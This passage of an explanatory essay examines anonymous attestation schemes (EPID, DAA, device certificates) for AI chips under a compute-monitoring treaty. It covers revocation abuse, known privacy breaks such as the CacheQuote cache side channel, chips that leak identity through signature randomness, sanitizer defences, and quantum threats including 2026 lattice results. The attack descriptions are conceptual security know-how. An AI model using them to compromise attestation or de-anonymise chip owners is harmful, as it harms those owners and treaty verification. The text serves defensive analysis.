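A public log of certificates would help. The issuer would have to enter every certificate in the log, which nobody could alter unnoticed, and verifiers would reject any certificate that wasn't there. Web browsers already apply a similar rule to websites. The inspectorate could then look for two certificates with the same chip identifier, or for more chips in the log than the factory had made. Some duplicates would be innocent, because an Intel processor gets a new certificate when its firmware changes. The log would therefore also have to show which certificate each new one replaced.

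Logging works less well for group signatures, because the device never shows its credential, so the verifier can't look it up. The device could instead use an accumulator to prove in zero knowledge that its credential is in the log, but it would have to update that proof as the log grew.

In either case the log contains keys, and somebody still has to check that each one belongs to a chip. This is probably easiest at the factory, where Shavit's directory of chips begins.

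### Disabling an honest chip

In the security model for the 2007 version of EPID, the revocation manager can revoke any valid member. It needs only one of the member's signatures, and every attestation supplies one. A revoked chip can still compute, but verifiers will reject its attestations, and its owner will appear to have cheated. If chips also needed a current licence to operate, as Representative Foster has proposed, a false revocation could shut a chip down.

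Brickell and Li's remedy for a manager that people don't completely trust is to have it publish evidence for every entry, which verifiers check for themselves:

| List | Published evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | The key with its credential | Whether the issuer invented the member |
| Suspect signatures | The complete signature | Whether the signed statement was false |
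| Devices the issuer wants to revoke | The device's enrolment record | Whether the issuer had a good reason |

The evidence for a revocation is strongest with stolen keys, since the manager shouldn't be able to publish a genuine chip's key unless it has leaked. It is much weaker for the signature list, because a valid signature shows only that some member of the group signed, which is also true of every honest attestation. A verifier that reports a suspicious signature also sends what Brickell and Li call physical evidence, but only the manager examines it.

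Publishing evidence doesn't keep the list short either. An issuer and a manager working together could invent 10,000 members, sign once as each, and list all the signatures. Every entry would pass the check. An honest device using the 2010 scheme would then need about three minutes for each attestation, at the speed of the laptop processor in Kumar and colleagues' test.

EPID makes it hard to single out a chip, because the manager usually doesn't know which chip made a signature. But it may know which site a signature came from, and could disable the whole site by listing every signature that arrived from there in a day.

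With device certificates, the manager can revoke exactly the chips it chooses. To disable the 3,000 chips that had moved to a site beside an air base, it would look up their serial numbers and add them to the list. A certificate revocation list doesn't have to contain evidence, not even a signature from the chip. A treaty could require evidence, such as the false attestation and an inspector's report contradicting it.

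Owners would also need a way to appeal. With either scheme they can find out which chip has stopped working and offer it for inspection. But an intact chip doesn't prove the revocation was wrong, because some methods of extracting a key leave no mark.

Another safeguard would be to require several offences before revoking a key. *BLAC* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2010) describes a way for a website to block anonymous users after a set number of offences, without a trusted third party. If a treaty set the number at three, a manager couldn't disable a chip by listing a single signature. But the manager could still disable a site by listing three days of signatures, and a thief could lie twice before the stolen key was revoked.

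### Sharing the powers

Brickell and Li note that their model can accommodate several issuers and revocation managers, but they don't discuss how rivals would divide the work. The simplest arrangement for issuing might be to require two certificates for each chip, one from the manufacturer and one from the international inspectorate, which would examine the chip first. Neither could then get a nonexistent chip accepted on its own. This would also work for group signatures if each chip had to prove that both parties had certified its secret key, f.

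Revocation is harder to share, for the same reason as the power to open signatures. If both sides must approve every entry, a state can protect its own stolen keys by refusing to list them. If either side can act alone, each can disable the other's honest chips. One compromise is to let either side suspend a chip for 30 days, like the hold on an Nvidia certificate, and make the suspension permanent only if both agree. A state could still abuse this, but the other side would see each suspension and could retaliate or complain.

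A shared log of revocation lists would also stop the manager from showing different lists to different devices. To find out which chip at one site made a certain signature, the manager could send that site a list containing the signature, see which chip fails to attest, and send everyone else a list without it. The manager signs every list, so an owner who kept a copy could prove that the two versions conflicted, but only after learning that another version existed. If devices accepted only lists that were in the log, the manager would have to make the search public.

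### Three failures of anonymity

Suppose these arrangements satisfied both sides. A state that chose anonymous attestation would still want to know whether its rival could see through it.

Brickell and Li show that, in theory, EPID keeps honest users anonymous even if the issuer or the revocation manager is corrupt. One condition is that somebody checks the group's public key, because an issuer that formed it incorrectly might be able to link signatures. The issuer publishes a proof that it formed the key correctly, which users need to check only once. A state could check the proof on its own computers before any of its chips enrolled.

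The proof also assumes that the device keeps f secret. *CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that Intel's SGX software could leak it. When a machine made an EPID signature, other software on the same machine could extract a little information about the calculation by monitoring the processor's cache, a small fast memory. The researchers could work out f after observing fewer than 7,500 signatures.

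This was enough to trace the machine with the same test that verifiers use for stolen keys, but not to forge attestations, because they didn't recover Intel's signature on f. They couldn't carry out the attack on Intel's service themselves, because SGX encrypted its EPID signatures so that only Intel could read them. They concluded that a malicious Intel could have broken the anonymity it had promised its customers.

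A treaty could put an inspectorate in a similar position. If the inspectorate had monitoring software on a state's servers and also received their attestations, it would have both things the attack requires. An owner could reduce the risk by keeping the inspectors' software off the processor that signs the attestations.

The second failure was in the design of DAA. Smyth and colleagues checked the original RSA-based scheme with ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in cryptographic protocols, and found a flaw that broke its privacy. An eavesdropper could exploit it in some circumstances, and a corrupt issuer and verifier could exploit it under weaker assumptions. By then the scheme was an international standard, and version 1.2 of the TPM, which had to support it, was in an estimated 500 million computers. Probably few owners were at risk, since by one estimate only 5% of these TPMs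 were switched on.

Smyth and colleagues repaired the scheme and showed that the new version met their definition of privacy. They caution that this kind of analysis treats the cryptographic operations as abstract symbols, so it can't rule out every real attack. For example, it would not have found the leak in SGX.

The third failure was in the TPM 2.0 interface, which lets the host computer ask the chip for parts of a signature. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed several faults that researchers had found in it. The published proof that a host couldn't produce attestations without its TPM was wrong. The host could also have the TPM apply its secret to numbers the host chose. On one common type of elliptic curve, this could reduce the security from 128 bits to 85, making the secret about nine trillion times easier to find. It also let somebody who took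 over the host identify attestations that the host had made years before the takeover.

The first attempts at repair created new problems. One added a random number, chosen by the TPM, to the finished signature, and a dishonest TPM could have used that number to leak its identity or key. Another restricted which numbers the TPM would apply its secret to. That would have ruled out EPID's signature lists, because a device has to apply its secret to the bases on the list to prove that it didn't make the signatures. Camenisch and colleagues designed an interface that avoided all these problems and needed only small changes to the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group had already adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the rest.

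All three failures are known because researchers published them, and each led to a repair or at least a warning. An intelligence agency that found a fourth would have no reason to publish it.

### Chips that give themselves away

A manufacturer could also build a chip that secretly leaks its owner's information through its signatures. An anonymous signature contains several random numbers, and the chip could replace them with numbers that look random but encode an identity only the manufacturer can read. The chip could leak its attestation key in the same way, allowing someone else to sign false statements in its name. The owner can test whether the signatures are valid, but not whether the numbers in them are random.

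This would be a serious worry for a state whose rival made its chips, as China's questions to Nvidia about alleged backdoors suggest.

Camenisch and others proposed one defence for DAA, which splits the attestation key between the TPM and its host so that neither can sign alone and the host contributes its own randomness. This suits a TPM because a different company usually makes the main processor. It suits SGX less well because the protected part and the rest of the processor are on the same piece of silicon, so an owner who distrusts one has little reason to trust the other.

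Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, propose a separate device called a sanitizer, which sits between the chip and the outside world:

1. When the chip enrols, the sanitizer contributes to the choice of its secret, so the manufacturer can't have fixed the secret in advance.
2. Whenever the chip signs, it gives the sanitizer a proof that it is still using that secret. The sanitizer checks the proof and removes it.
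3. The sanitizer replaces the randomness in the signature with its own, which erases any hidden message, and passes the signature on.

The sanitizer holds no secrets, so an attacker who reads its memory gains nothing. It could be a company's network gateway, with a processor from a different manufacturer. The owner could put several sanitizers in a row, and the scheme would work as long as one of them had good random numbers unknown to the adversary.

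This might suit a data centre under inspection. The host state could build the sanitizer itself with little risk to the inspectorate, because a sanitizer with no signing key shouldn't be able to forge an attestation. It could block one, but the chip would then count as absent.

Signatures with the extra protection are shorter than ordinary EPID signatures once the signature list reaches seven entries. Faonio and colleagues count 28 numbers (strictly, group elements) in each of their signatures plus two for every entry on the list, compared with 8 plus five per entry for ordinary EPID. With 1,000 entries, their signatures contain 2,028 numbers, against 5,008.

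But a sanitizer cleans only the signatures. A dishonest chip might still identify itself through the timing of its replies or other network traffic, so the owner would have to control those as well. Even with device certificates, which identify the chip openly, hidden messages could leak what it is computing.

### What a quantum computer could do to old signatures

Quantum computers threaten DAA and EPID in two ways. The first is forgery. In the elliptic-curve DAA scheme, the issuer publishes X = g^x. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate x, find the issuer's other secret, y, in the same way, and then certify any number of invented chips. In the RSA scheme, the attacker could factor n, with the same result. States could prevent this by replacing the scheme before anybody built such a computer.

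They couldn't protect old signatures that way. Suppose a device in the toy group attested twice, showing pseudonym 13 for base 3 and pseudonym 9 for base 2. A quantum computer could work out from the first pair that f is 5. Since 2^5 leaves a remainder of 9, the second signature came from the same device. A rival that had stored ten years of attestations could repeat this for all of them, even if the chips had since switched to a safer scheme.

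The rival could also identify the chip if the issuer had kept a record to match against f, such as an enrolment pseudonym or a signature from the factory. Otherwise, the rival could only link the chip's signatures to each other.

A treaty could reduce this danger by keeping the signatures in the country. A computer at the data centre, guarded by both sides, might check the attestations and report only how many different chips had signed. Device certificates don't have this problem, because they don't hide which device signed.

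### Replacing the pseudonym with a noisy one

Most of the proposed replacements use lattices. In *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID*, by El Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, the device multiplies the base by its secret instead of raising it to a power, and adds a small random error. In a simplified version with ordinary numbers modulo 97, if the base is 40, the secret is 7 and the error is 2, the pseudonym is 40 · 7 + 2 = 282, which reduces to 88.

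A verifier that finds 7 on the list of stolen keys computes 40 · 7, which leaves a remainder of 86 when divided by 97. This is only 2 away from 88, so the verifier rejects the signature. A listed key of 5 gives 200, which leaves 6. That is 15 away from 88, wrapping around at 97, so 5 isn't the device's key. The signature list works much as it does in EPID, except that the verifier checks whether two disguised values are close together instead of equal.

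With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility. The real scheme uses polynomials with many coefficients, and recovering the secret from such noisy products is a problem called Ring-LWE (for "learning with errors"). Lattice schemes rely on this problem being hard even for a quantum computer.

Quantum-resistant signatures have also become much smaller. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice-Based DAA* (Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, 2019) reduced DAA signatures to about 2 megabytes, at least 100 times smaller than in earlier quantum-resistant versions. A later lattice design produces signatures of only 38 kilobytes. For EPID, the newest lattice scheme is by Jeudy and Sanders (Eurocrypt 2026).

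### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind lattice cryptography. It applies to structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes cryptography faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the algorithm covers some versions of Ring-LWE and a related problem, Module-LWE. A group of cryptographers wrote the assessment, and some of them had seen the results two weeks earlier.

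The algorithm's running time is roughly n^(poly(k) · log n), where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and k, the rank, is the number of polynomials the structure combines. If k is fixed, this grows far more slowly than an exponential as n increases. For n = 256, for example, n^(log n) is 2^64, whereas 2^n is 2^256. But these figures leave out constants and the effect of k, which are enormous. CIRG estimates that, for the smallest versions of the American government's lattice standards, the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, much more than the best earlier attacks need.

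El Kassem and colleagues' scheme uses the family of structures that the algorithm attacks, with polynomials that have n coefficients, where n is a power of two. Both this scheme and the DAA scheme from 2019 assume that Ring-LWE is hard. The result therefore concerns the theory behind both schemes, but it doesn't show that anyone could break them in practice. CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs doesn't carry over to them directly, because it depends on the exact sizes of the numbers.

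Ring-LWE schemes may be more exposed to the new algorithm than the government standards are. The standards reach higher security levels by increasing k, and the algorithm gets much slower as k grows. A Ring-LWE scheme normally has to increase n instead, and the algorithm improves most on earlier attacks when n is large. However, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, far beyond the 256 to 1,024 in the standards.

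Experts have differed on how much the result shows. Before Anthropic released the paper, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers (Aaronson, *Now It Can Be Told*, 2026). He later added that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the algorithm's dependence on rank (quoted in Tsai, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, 2026). Confidence in Ring-LWE was already in dispute. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued that its well-known hardness proofs start from an assumption about "ideal lattices" that no expert would now rely on.

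CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly. If the attack became practical, new firmware might protect a chip's future attestations, but an attacker could still use the noisy pseudonyms in its old ones to recover its secret. A state that wants decades of anonymity therefore has more reason to be cautious than a website that can change its keys next year.

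One cautious option is to use unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on them and some new evidence of their security, but they are less efficient, and somebody would have to design an attestation scheme around them. The other option is to avoid lattices, as the hash-based EPID scheme that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 does. That scheme can handle groups of up to 2^60 members.

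Signatures that are large and slow to make would be unworkable for a film service, but they are less of a problem for an AI chip that reports once a month. Even if each signature took 10 megabytes, 100,000 chips would send the inspectorate only about 1 terabyte a month, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.
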